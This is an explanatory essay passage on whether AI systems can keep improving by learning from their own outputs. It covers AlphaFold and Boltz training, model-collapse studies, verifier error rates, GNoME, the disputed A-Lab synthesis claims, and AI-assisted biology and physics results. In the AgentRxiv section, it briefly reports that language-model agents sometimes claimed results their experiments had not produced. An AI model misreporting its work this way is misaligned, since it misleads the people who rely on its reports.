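When SeedFold's developers stopped training it on AI predictions partway through, its accuracy on the structure of individual proteins fell immediately. They think this happened because newer designs must learn from examples the facts about three-dimensional geometry that were built into AlphaFold 2, and about 180,000 measured structures are too few for that.

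AlphaFold 3 learned about structure from both predictions and measurements, but it learned to estimate its own accuracy only from measurements. A model can still learn something about folding from a predicted structure that is slightly wrong, but to learn how wrong its predictions tend to be, it needs measured structures to compare them with.

The developers also had to correct AlphaFold 3's tendency to predict compact shapes for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. AlphaFold-Multimer, an older model, shows such stretches as loose ribbons, so the developers added its predictions to the training data. This corrected the error, but people first had to notice it and know which model to use.

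Boltz-2 comes closest to a second round of the loop, because it learned about complexes of several molecules partly from predictions by its predecessor, Boltz-1. The developers accepted fairly uncertain predictions for single proteins but set strict confidence thresholds for complexes. Measured structures and data on molecular motion still made up 60% of the training data.

Even small errors in predicted structures can substantially harm models trained on them. In *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained four models to propose sequences for given shapes, as ESM-IF1 does. They trained each model once on measured structures and once on AlphaFold's predictions for comparable proteins. The two sets of structures differed by only about 0.2 ångströms on average. When tested on measured structures, the models trained on measurements recovered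 34% to 44% of the original amino acids, while those trained on predictions recovered 17% to 28%. PiFold dropped from best of the four to worst when trained on predictions instead of measurements.

Bond lengths and angles in AlphaFold's structures cluster more tightly around typical values than those in the PDB. A model that learns to design sequences from AlphaFold's structures can pick up regularities that come from how AlphaFold places atoms and are missing from real proteins. Training on these structures hurt the stronger models' performance more, probably because they were better at finding such regularities. Some of the variation in the PDB comes from the experiments rather than from real differences between proteins, which may explain part of the gap.

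The error would have been easy to miss because it became obvious only on measured structures. During training, the models' scores improved in much the same way on both kinds of data, and Tan and colleagues note that a model trained on predictions may do well on other predictions. As a remedy, they trained another network to repair measured structures that they had deliberately damaged, then applied it to AlphaFold's output. They report significant improvements, but this network also needs measured structures to learn from. ESM-IF1's results suggest that predictions can help with the original task when training also includes measured structures.

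### Model collapse

The protein models all had real structures to learn from. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation of models learns mainly from the previous generation's output. The model first loses the rare cases, or the "tails" of the distribution, which they call early model collapse. In late model collapse, its output narrows until it barely resembles the original data.

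A normal distribution, or bell curve, is enough to show the effect. A researcher could draw 100 samples from one with a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely the values spread. The researcher would then fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. The next round would discard the old samples, draw 100 new ones from the fitted curve, and fit again.

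The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. The samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate tends to come out low. With n samples, its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the variance of the curve they came from. For 100 samples that is 0.99, and every round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99 again:

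expected variance after k rounds = 0.99<sup>k</sup>

The expected variance falls to half of the original after 69 rounds and to about 37% after 100. A typical run ends with about 13%, because a few runs with unusually high variance raise the average. Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 samples in each round, the expected variance after 100 rounds would be 99% of the original.

Statisticians can correct the low estimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance at 1. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 as the number of rounds grows, as long as the sample size stays the same. This happens because the random errors multiply from round to round, so a rise and a fall of the same percentage leave the variance lower than it started. For example, if the variance rises by half in one round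 and falls by half in the next, it ends at 0.75 of its starting value.

Rare cases can disappear much sooner. An outcome that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 samples. If the next model learns only from those samples, it gives the outcome a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. This is especially worrying in science, where unusual results are often the ones worth following up.

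Besides the limited number of samples, Shumailov and colleagues name two sources of error in language models that can add up over the generations. The model may be unable to represent the true distribution, just as a single bell curve can't represent data with two peaks, or the training method may fail to find the best fit.

Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained the model on the real articles, had it write a replacement for every passage, trained the next generation on the replacements, and repeated this through nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. When later rounds included no original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each round kept a random 10% of the original text, it rose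 only slightly. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues showed that collapse can happen, under conditions that made it likely. They did not filter the output, and their method of generating text favoured the most probable continuations, which removes rare ones even before training starts. Their model was also tiny by current standards. They attribute collapse to indiscriminate use of generated content, and find that models can still learn part of the task from such content.

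### Why keeping the original data helps

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most earlier studies replaced the old data in every round, whereas real training sets tend to grow. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. The models' predictions got worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous set, but stayed as good or improved slightly when the new stories were added to the originals and all the earlier generations' stories.

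The size of the training set doesn't explain this result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also gave later models equally large sets made up only of generated stories, and those models still got worse, though more slowly. (The "original" stories had themselves come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so for this purpose it mattered less that a human wrote them than that they stayed in the data.)

The results were similar for a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. For a model that generates faces, accumulating data only slowed the decline. After several rounds, the model still produced faces that differed from one another in major ways, but it no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

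For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, the difference has an exact form. Let c be the average error of the first model, which learns from real data only. If every later model learns only from its predecessor's output, the error after n rounds is

c × n

If the data accumulate, it is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n<sup>2</sup>)

The fractions shrink because the batch from round n is only 1/n of the accumulated data, and squaring the error makes this 1/n<sup>2</sup>. Their sum never exceeds π<sup>2</sup>/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original if the data are replaced and about 1.63 times if they accumulate.

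Even in the better of these results, 99 rounds of generated data leave the model somewhat less accurate than it was after the first round, despite having a hundred times as much data. If every round had added real measurements instead, the same formula would give an error less than a hundredth of the original. Keeping the original data prevents the error from growing out of control, but generated data that nobody has checked adds no new information about the world.

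Researchers who seem to disagree about collapse sometimes define it differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that grows without bound. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, which compares a model's error with the error it would have after training on the same amount of natural data. The accumulating regression collapses only by the stricter standard. This difference in definitions may partly explain why *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of synthetic data may induce collapse. The stricter standard is more useful for a discovery loop, because the company running the loop could have spent the money on measurements instead.

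Later work has found that keeping old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data stays in the mixture, and how the training set grows. *SynthSentry* (2026) lists degradation in models that generate images and computer code, and describes language models that remain fluent while becoming less accurate. Fluent text is therefore poor evidence that a model's science is still sound.

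### Why checking decides the outcome

The models so far have accepted every result or filtered results by their own confidence. A check that uses outside information changes the problem, because each acceptance or rejection gives the model information it could not have worked out from its own output. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) argues that a perfect verifier could keep repeated training stable. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data was much more useful than the full unverified set, and in some cases better than a full set written by people.

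Real verifiers make mistakes. The verifier in the earlier example passed 5% of the false candidates, and most of the discoveries it accepted were false. A much lower error rate doesn't solve the problem. If 1% of 10,000 proposed drug targets are right, a verifier that accepts all of the right ones and only 1% of the wrong ones still accepts 99 wrong targets along with the 100 right ones. That error rate would be excellent for a laboratory test.

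In general, if a share p of the candidates is right, and the verifier accepts every right one and a share f of the wrong ones, the wrong share of what it accepts is

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

If the next round uses harder questions and only 0.1% of the candidates are right, the same verifier accepts 10 right targets and about 100 wrong ones, so 91% of the data is wrong. R-Zero's training data deteriorated similarly as its problems became harder, although its checking also got worse. To keep the wrong share at one half, the verifier's error rate has to fall about as fast as the share of candidates that are right.

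Protein structure is a much easier case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of a model's predictions are good enough to train on, and that a poor filter accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Of 10,000 predictions, it accepts 7,200 good and 400 bad, so only about 5% of the training data is bad. If the same filter were applied to proposed discoveries of which only 1% were right, about 96% of those it accepted would be wrong. AlphaFold 2 could use its own confidence as a filter because it was already right most of the time, while a system looking for new drug targets or laws of physics usually isn't.

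A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. An independent check that also accepts 1% of wrong targets would reduce the 99 wrong ones to about one, but another AI model trained on the same papers may accept nearly all of them. When a model learns from many examples, random errors partly cancel, but errors that the examples share, such as the tidiness of AlphaFold's structures, don't.

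A verifier can also cause harm by rejecting too much. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* considers organizations that have little data of their own and select the synthetic examples that best fit it. This selection removes variety, and repeated training drives the model towards collapse. Confidence filters carry a similar risk, because a correct prediction that contradicts most of what a model has learned will often get a low score. Lowering the threshold would let through more of these correct predictions, but also many more wrong ones.

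### What this means for the discovery loop

Model collapse doesn't rule out the discovery loop. The worst results came from experiments that threw away the original data and accepted every output, and a company with valuable measurements has no reason to do either. It can keep everything people have written and measured, add AI-made results, and go back to an earlier model if a new one is worse. Predictions that somebody has checked may also be good training data, even if an AI made them.

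But AlphaFold 2's success is weak evidence for a loop that keeps improving. Jumper and colleagues describe one round of self-distillation, and much of what it added came from real sequences that the first network had not used. Further rounds on the same sequences would add less. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite an analysis by Mobahi and colleagues of models that learn repeatedly from their predecessors' predictions. The repetition helps at first by smoothing out quirks of the training data, but eventually it smooths out the real patterns too, and the predictions shrink to zero. Mixing in measured data, as in the protein models' training, should at least delay this.

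More predictions also cannot reveal a mistake that all of them share. If AlphaFold gets a whole family of proteins wrong in the same way, another 100,000 predictions for that family will repeat the error with the same confidence. A single measured structure could expose it. Untested predictions may therefore be most useful for choosing what to measure, with priority given to cases where good models disagree or where a wrong answer would change the most. The model would then learn from the measurements, but only as quickly and cheaply as a laboratory can produce them.

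## Results that need experiments: materials, biology and physics

A laboratory test uses materials and machine time and takes days or months, so developers usually run faster checks on a computer first. A neural network might score a million candidate materials, a physics simulation might examine the best ten thousand, and a laboratory might try to make fifty. The software then uses the laboratory's measurements to choose the next fifty.

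In a closed-loop laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Unless someone also trains the software on the measurements, it learns nothing lasting from them, and the laboratory only resembles the discovery loop.

### GNoME

Google DeepMind retrained GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) on GNoME's own results, using a simulation to verify them. The system looked for new inorganic crystals, the kind of material in battery electrodes and computer chips. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes the search for stable crystals. A crystal is stable if no other arrangement or mixture of the same atoms has a lower energy. For example, a proposed crystal with an energy of −2.0 units per atom would pass if the best known competitor had −1.9, but it would fail if someone later found a competitor at −2.1.

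Each round began with a large number of candidates. Some were known crystals with some atoms swapped for other elements. For others, the program started with only a chemical formula and tried random arrangements of the atoms. A graph network, which treats atoms as points and connects neighbouring ones, estimated how stable each candidate was. Merchant and colleagues then tested the most promising candidates with density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximate method for calculating a material's energy from quantum mechanics. DFT is more reliable than the network but needs far more computing power. They added the results to the training data, retrained the network and started the next round.

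The hit rate is the share of candidates that DFT confirmed as stable. Over six rounds, it rose from below 6% to above 80% for candidates that came from known crystals, and from below 3% to about 33% for those that began as a formula. Finding 1,000 stable crystals takes almost 17,000 DFT calculations at a hit rate of 6%, but 1,250 at 80%.

This is some of the best published evidence that an AI system can improve by learning from its own checked discoveries. The network also became more accurate on crystals that differed from those in its training data. Graphcore Research's *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery* highlights a test on crystals from random searches, where the error kept falling as the training set grew.

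Google DeepMind (2023) reported that GNoME found 2.2 million new crystals that were more stable than any competing material known before the project. Only 380,000 of them remained stable when they were also compared with GNoME's other discoveries. Berkeley Lab (2023) reported that these 380,000 would be added to the Materials Project, the public database that supplied GNoME's first training data.

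DFT calculates the energy of a perfect crystal at absolute zero, which doesn't determine whether a chemist can make the crystal or would want to. When GNoME's results came out, other laboratories had independently made 736 of its crystals, or about one for every 500 on the final list. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Some contained radioactive elements too scarce to build anything from. GNoME's training rewarded only low energy, so it didn't discourage such compounds.

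Finding a mistake in DFT itself requires making a sample in the lab and testing it. More DFT results can't expose the mistake, just as more AlphaFold predictions can't expose the errors they share. Training on those results would only teach the network to propose more of the crystals that DFT wrongly predicts to be stable, and its hit rate, as measured by DFT, would rise.

### The A-Lab dispute

Berkeley Lab's A-Lab is a closed-loop laboratory for making inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes its first long run and appeared in *Nature* on the same day as GNoME's results. The targets were compounds that the Materials Project predicted to be stable, with GNoME's data used as a further check.

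For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Every crystal structure scatters X-rays in a characteristic pattern, so software could compare the measured pattern with the one predicted for the target. If the sample contained too little of the target, another program used the failed reactions to choose a new recipe.

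Berkeley Lab announced that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Recipes based on the published literature were enough for 35 of the 41. The other six, about 15%, needed the closed loop, in which a program learned from failed attempts. Most of the success therefore came from what chemists had already published.

Chemists soon challenged the result. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each product and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automatic X-ray analysis was unreliable and that the predictions ignored disorder. The predicted crystals had a separate set of positions for each element, but in real crystals two similar metals often share the same positions at random, and the result may be a material that chemists have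 known for decades. Leeman and colleagues thought disorder probably affected two-thirds of the claimed successes. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar X-ray patterns, so software set up to identify the ordered version may well report it when the sample is actually disordered.

The A-Lab team later re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. *Author Correction* removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. It confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 and classed the other four as inconclusive. The success rate falls from 71% to 63% if the removed compound is also dropped from the list of targets.

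The team conceded more on novelty. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and they changed "novel" in the paper's title to "inorganic". Making 36 of 57 targets with little human help is still a considerable engineering achievement, but it isn't evidence of two discoveries a day.

The robots worked as intended, and the weak point was the software that interpreted their measurements. If the A-Lab had trained its next model on every success it reported, the training data would have included the doubtful identifications as experimental facts, which developers tend to trust more than predictions. Human chemists found the problem by examining X-ray patterns, a slow process that closed-loop laboratories aim to avoid.

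Ekin Doğuş Çubuk worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab before he co-founded Periodic Labs, which hopes to train AI on this kind of measurement. Periodic does not appear to have published a comparable account yet, with a list of targets, the number it made and the raw X-ray patterns. With that information, outside chemists could check Periodic's results the way they checked and corrected the A-Lab's claims. The most detailed recent figures from a closed-loop laboratory come from biology.

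### A closed loop for making proteins

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory to work on cell-free protein synthesis. In this method, scientists take the protein-making machinery out of cells and run it in a liquid mixture, so they don't have to keep the cells alive. The mixture has many ingredients that affect each other, so finding the best proportions takes a lot of trial and error.

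In each round, GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, the robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 analysed the data and proposed the next batch. *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40% in Autonomous Lab Collaboration* reports six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures on 580 plates. According to R&D World, the six rounds took six months.

The cost of the ingredients fell to $422 per gram of protein from an earlier record of $698, SynBioBeta reports. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the companies' own paper, also reports a 27% increase in titer, the amount of protein per litre. If both figures describe the same mixture, it cost about 23% less per litre, and the higher titer accounts for the rest of the saving. The companies made these measurements themselves, and the cost per gram excludes the robots, the building and GPT-5.

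The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the experiment's limitations "significant". An obvious one is that the headline result covers only a standard test protein that glows green. A machine can read the glow of thousands of samples quickly and reliably, but most proteins that a drug company wants don't glow, and checking whether they work takes longer. GPT-5 also appears to have carried its findings from round to round only as data, so although the mixture improved a great deal, the model may have been no more capable at the end of the project than at the start.

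The result could still help later experiments. Reshma Shetty, a founder of Ginkgo and co-author of the paper, told SynBioBeta that cheaper protein production lets researchers collect more data for the same money. The discovery would then modestly speed up the search for others, whether or not any AI system trains on the result.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzymes

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that seemed to need much less human help. Its biologists had asked Claude, the company's AI model, to search DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that about 950 AI agents searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, they picked out 3,500, then narrowed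 these to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme.

The pattern came from viruses that infect bacteria, and it resembled part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The company acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme and claimed only to have discovered the surrounding system.

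A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their findings, but they had shared key ones with Claude, which they had used for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times.

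Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. NDTV notes that there is no established evidence that Mestre's work contributed to the result. The overlap alone doesn't show that it did, because both groups had access to the DNA sequences, and two competent searches of the same database may well find the same pattern. But outsiders can't rule out a leak, because they can't inspect the training data and Anthropic didn't publish the exact prompts. An independent auditor with access to both could probably settle much of the question.

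The dispute shows why it has become harder to establish that an AI system discovered something by itself. Until recently, a researcher who couldn't find a result in the published literature could reasonably conclude that it was new to the system. Searching the literature is no longer enough, because scientists now type unpublished results into commercial AI models every day. Mathematicians raised a similar complaint after OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem.

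Even if Claude worked entirely alone, much of the science remains to be done. Anthropic says a search like Claude's can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, but nobody knows yet what ART does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News that the results were interesting but "don't demonstrate gene editing". The next step is to find out what the molecules do in a living cell, which agents can't determine with certainty from a DNA sequence, however many are used.

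### Physics that a computer can check

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) groups physics with mathematics as a field where ideas "can often be evaluated without touching the physical world". That is true of part of physics. Physicists have known the equations that govern a radio antenna since the nineteenth century, and computers solve them so accurately that engineers trust a simulated design before anyone builds it. An AI system could practise on millions of simulated antennas, much as AlphaZero practised on games. Simulation is a weaker check when the equations are known but too hard to solve, as with the electrons in many superconductors, and it provides no check when physicists are still looking for the equations.

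Theoretical physicists also do long calculations within theories they already accept, and AI has become very good at these calculations. The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes a problem that Andrew Strominger of Harvard and his colleagues had been stuck on. It concerned gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week breaking down the proof, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

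To test this ability on problems that no model could have seen, Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected small unpublished results from other physicists, each of which takes a leading expert about a day to work out. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the best models solved about 60% of a preliminary set in September, and that GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90% of the full set. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives 49 out of 50 for what appears to be the same test, at under $3 per problem when Astra could use the internet and computing tools. The physicists first marked several of Astra's answers as wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

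That reversal supports David Silver's objection to human feedback, since a developer who rewarded only answers that matched the experts' would have penalized some correct ones. But the problems had definite answers, and the physicists could settle a disagreement by rechecking the algebra. iXBT adds that models are still better at answering a question they are given than at choosing an important one or recognizing when to change direction.

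Some of this work is rigorous enough for a proof checker to verify. *AI and Chiral Fermions* discusses a preprint by Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist visiting OpenAI, about putting certain particles on a grid of points so that their behaviour has an exact mathematical definition. Martin Lüscher had solved a simpler case in 1998. Craig proposed a strategy for extending that solution, Astra led the proof, and the checks included verification in Lean. Lean can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, which is a large part of what this problem requires, but not that nature obeys those assumptions.

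### The quantum gravity preprint

Physicists have no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. The usual method, which calculates quantum effects as a series of small corrections, produces infinities when applied to gravity. In November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at OpenAI and is affiliated with Stanford, posted a proposal for avoiding them, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. The paper credits months of back-and-forth work with GPT-6 Astra for several of the calculations and proofs. That work used about 400 million tokens, and OpenAI supplied the computing power.

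The proposal covers gravity without matter. Chandrasekaran takes a region of spacetime bounded by null cones, the surfaces that light traces out as it spreads from a point or converges on one. Einstein's equations constrain what can happen on these surfaces. He first solves these constraints in non-quantum gravity, then applies the rules of quantum mechanics only to the quantities that remain free. To describe a larger region, he joins smaller ones and sums over all the possible states on the boundary between them. He argues that each of these sums is finite.

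He then tests the theory on questions with known answers. A calculation of a pair of gravitons appearing and disappearing gives a finite result, whereas the usual series gives an infinite one. The theory also reproduces the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, including a small correction that the physicist Ashoke Sen had derived in a different way. For large, smooth spacetimes, it reproduces Einstein's equations. These agreements would be impressive, but they are all with other theories.

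Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, accepts in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that the non-quantum part of Chandrasekaran's paper looks sound, but says that the paper solves none of the big problems that stalled this approach in the 1980s. Solving the restrictions before applying quantum mechanics can give a different theory from solving them afterwards, and Chandrasekaran doesn't check whether it does. The theory must also give the same physics whatever coordinates someone uses to label points in spacetime, which is a central requirement of general relativity. According to Oppenheim, the paper assumes this instead of proving it.

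He also objects to the tests. The entropy calculation doesn't count a black hole's microscopic states, which a quantum theory of gravity should be able to do. The argument that a region has finitely many independent states assumes a finite quantity that already implies the conclusion. The recovery of Einstein's equations depends on an energy operator that, he says, the paper never constructs.

Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this approach and look for progress on each. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, avoids seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim admits that he hasn't checked all of this, and he has a competing theory. His specific objections are more useful than the count because other physicists can check the steps he questions.

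Peter Woit of Columbia University, replying to readers under his blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, called the paper "worthless slop" and asked why anyone should spend time on it after so many failed claims about quantum gravity. His impatience is understandable, but it doesn't refute the paper. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki" odnaleziony* collects more opinions. Astrophysicist Hontas Farmer said that the paper contained no testable hypotheses. Physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more favourable, calling it an interesting project and estimating that the same amount of work would once have taken years.

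Farmer had explained the general difficulty a few days before the preprint appeared, in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026). Einstein's theory of gravity matched a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, but it gained much of its standing by also predicting how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, which astronomers measured during an eclipse in 1919. Quantum gravity already has several mathematically sophisticated candidate theories, but no observation yet favours one of them. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong at energies roughly a million billion times those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. Physicists may find an indirect test, but faster theorizing, whether by humans or AI, cannot replace testing.

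A discovery loop in this field would therefore produce papers much faster than anyone could tell which were right. Experts can catch errors, as Oppenheim tried to do, but a theory without errors may still not describe our universe. Chandrasekaran himself says in Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) that it takes human judgement to decide whether a result is legitimate or relevant.

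### How waiting slows the loop

Where an experiment is possible, the time it takes limits how much research speeds up when thinking gets faster. Suppose one cycle of research takes 10 days, with 9 days of thinking and 1 day of experiment. An AI system that thinks 100 times faster needs only 0.09 days for the thinking. The experiment still takes 1 day, so the whole cycle takes 1.09 days, which is about 9.2 times faster than before.

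If e is the experiment's share of the original cycle and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (e + (1 − e)/s)

However large s becomes, this never exceeds 1/e.

| Experiment's share of the cycle | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The protein project took about a month per round. If GPT-5's reasoning took one day of each month, a model that reasoned instantly would have finished the six rounds only six days sooner, and a faster robot would have helped more. In the 10-day example, once thinking is 100 times faster, cutting the experiment from one day to half a day raises the overall speed-up from 9.2 times to about 17 times.

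Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed these limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asked how much more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same, since extra pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. He named five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where clever people already have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict. Laws, habits and the need for consent restrict what people can do. Finally, some things are physically impossible.

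Amodei nevertheless expected very large gains. He argued that intelligence is badly constrained at first but overcomes many of the constraints over time, for instance by inventing a better measurement or replacing an animal experiment with one on cells. He pointed out that biologists had known about CRISPR's repeating DNA since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. A more capable mind might have seen it sooner, with no new data. He predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about tenfold. That is possible under the arithmetic above only if waiting makes up no more than about a tenth of research time today, or if AI also shortens the waiting.

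Parallel laboratories are one way to shorten the wait for experimental results. In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, credits the protein result to experiments that ran around the clock and shared data across about a hundred hypotheses at once, rather than to GPT-5 being smarter than scientists. Kelly also expects automation to yield ten times as much data per dollar, though he sells automated laboratories and Sequoia is an investor.

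Running experiments in parallel helps less when each one depends on the result of the one before. If each test takes a day, 100 laboratories can test 1,000 unrelated compounds in 10 days, while one laboratory would need 1,000 days. But suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest temperature at which a reaction works, out of 1,024 settings. One laboratory can find it in 10 days by always testing the middle of the remaining range. With 31 laboratories, each day's tests divide the range into 32 parts, so the search takes 2 days. Saving only one more day would take 1,023 laboratories.

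Some waiting can't be shortened by dividing the work. A trial testing whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years can enrol patients sooner if it uses 1,000 hospitals, but it must still follow them for five years. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. This is partly right, since a trial generally needs only a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large, and a dramatic effect may also show early. But a more effective drug doesn't shorten the wait for rare side effects that take years to appear.

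Better simulation reduces the number of experiments needed. If one candidate in 100 works, a laboratory has to test about 100 to find a success, but if a simulation discards enough failures to raise the rate to one in 10, the laboratory needs only about 10 tests. GNoME's rising hit rate saved DFT calculations in the same way. The A-Lab showed the risk of relying on simulation, because the predictions left out disorder and nobody could have learned that from the predictions alone. No simulation of a living cell is yet nearly as reliable as DFT, which is itself less reliable than the equations for an antenna. Building one that reliable would require a great many measurements of cells, so laboratories would first have to do many of the experiments that it might eventually replace.

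## AI systems that build on research written by AI

An AI system can also use an earlier discovery without being trained on it, by reading the paper that reports it while working on a new problem. Its weights don't change, so it keeps nothing when the task ends, and the next copy has to read the paper too.

The most literal form of the claim that AI will build on its own discoveries, and in some ways the most plausible, is that AI systems will read and use research written by AI. A theorem might make no difference to a model as training data, but having it in context can let the model solve a problem that depends on it. Any company's model can use a published result on the day it appears. Human science already works this way. Today's mathematicians have much the same brains as Euclid had, but they can prove far more because they start from what other people wrote down.

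Reading earlier research gives an AI system a better starting point, but it doesn't make the system a better researcher, and it passes on mistakes. If each paper in a chain relies on the one before and has a 90% chance of adding no mistakes of its own, the tenth has about a 35% chance of being sound. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can largely remove this problem. Once Lean has accepted a lemma (a smaller result that helps to prove a larger one), a human or AI can use it by name in a later proof without understanding the lemma's proof or trusting its author.

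### Agents that read each other's papers

Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor tested the idea directly in *AgentRxiv* (2025) by setting up groups of language-model agents as small laboratories. Each laboratory read the literature, planned an experiment, wrote and ran the code, and put a report on a shared server modelled on scientific preprint sites. The task was to find better ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems.

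With no special technique, GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems. Agents that could read earlier agents' papers eventually found a technique that raised this to 78.2%, while agents without access levelled off at about 74%. Roughly half of the gain therefore came from reading the papers. When three laboratories worked in parallel and shared their papers, the best technique reached 79.8%. The laboratories reached a given score sooner than one working alone, but used more computing power to do so, partly because they repeated each other's work.

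This is better evidence than most in this area because it includes a comparison with agents denied access, but the gain is small and may be overstated. The agents chose techniques by their scores on the same 500 problems that Schmidgall and Moor used to report the result. A score near 75% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so the best of several dozen attempts will usually look better than it is. On tests in other subjects, the best technique improved results by only 3.3% on average. Agents also sometimes reported results that their experiments hadn't produced, so people had to check the best results. The agents discovered a way to prompt another model, and nobody then used it to make the agents better at research.

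The first version of The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built with university researchers in 2024, reads an archive of its earlier ideas before it proposes the next one. Each entry describes an idea and an experiment to test it, and includes the system's own scores for how interesting, new and feasible the idea is. The archive can also include review scores for finished papers. It helps the system avoid repeating itself, but it is much less useful for building on earlier ideas, because a high score for novelty doesn't show whether an idea was right.

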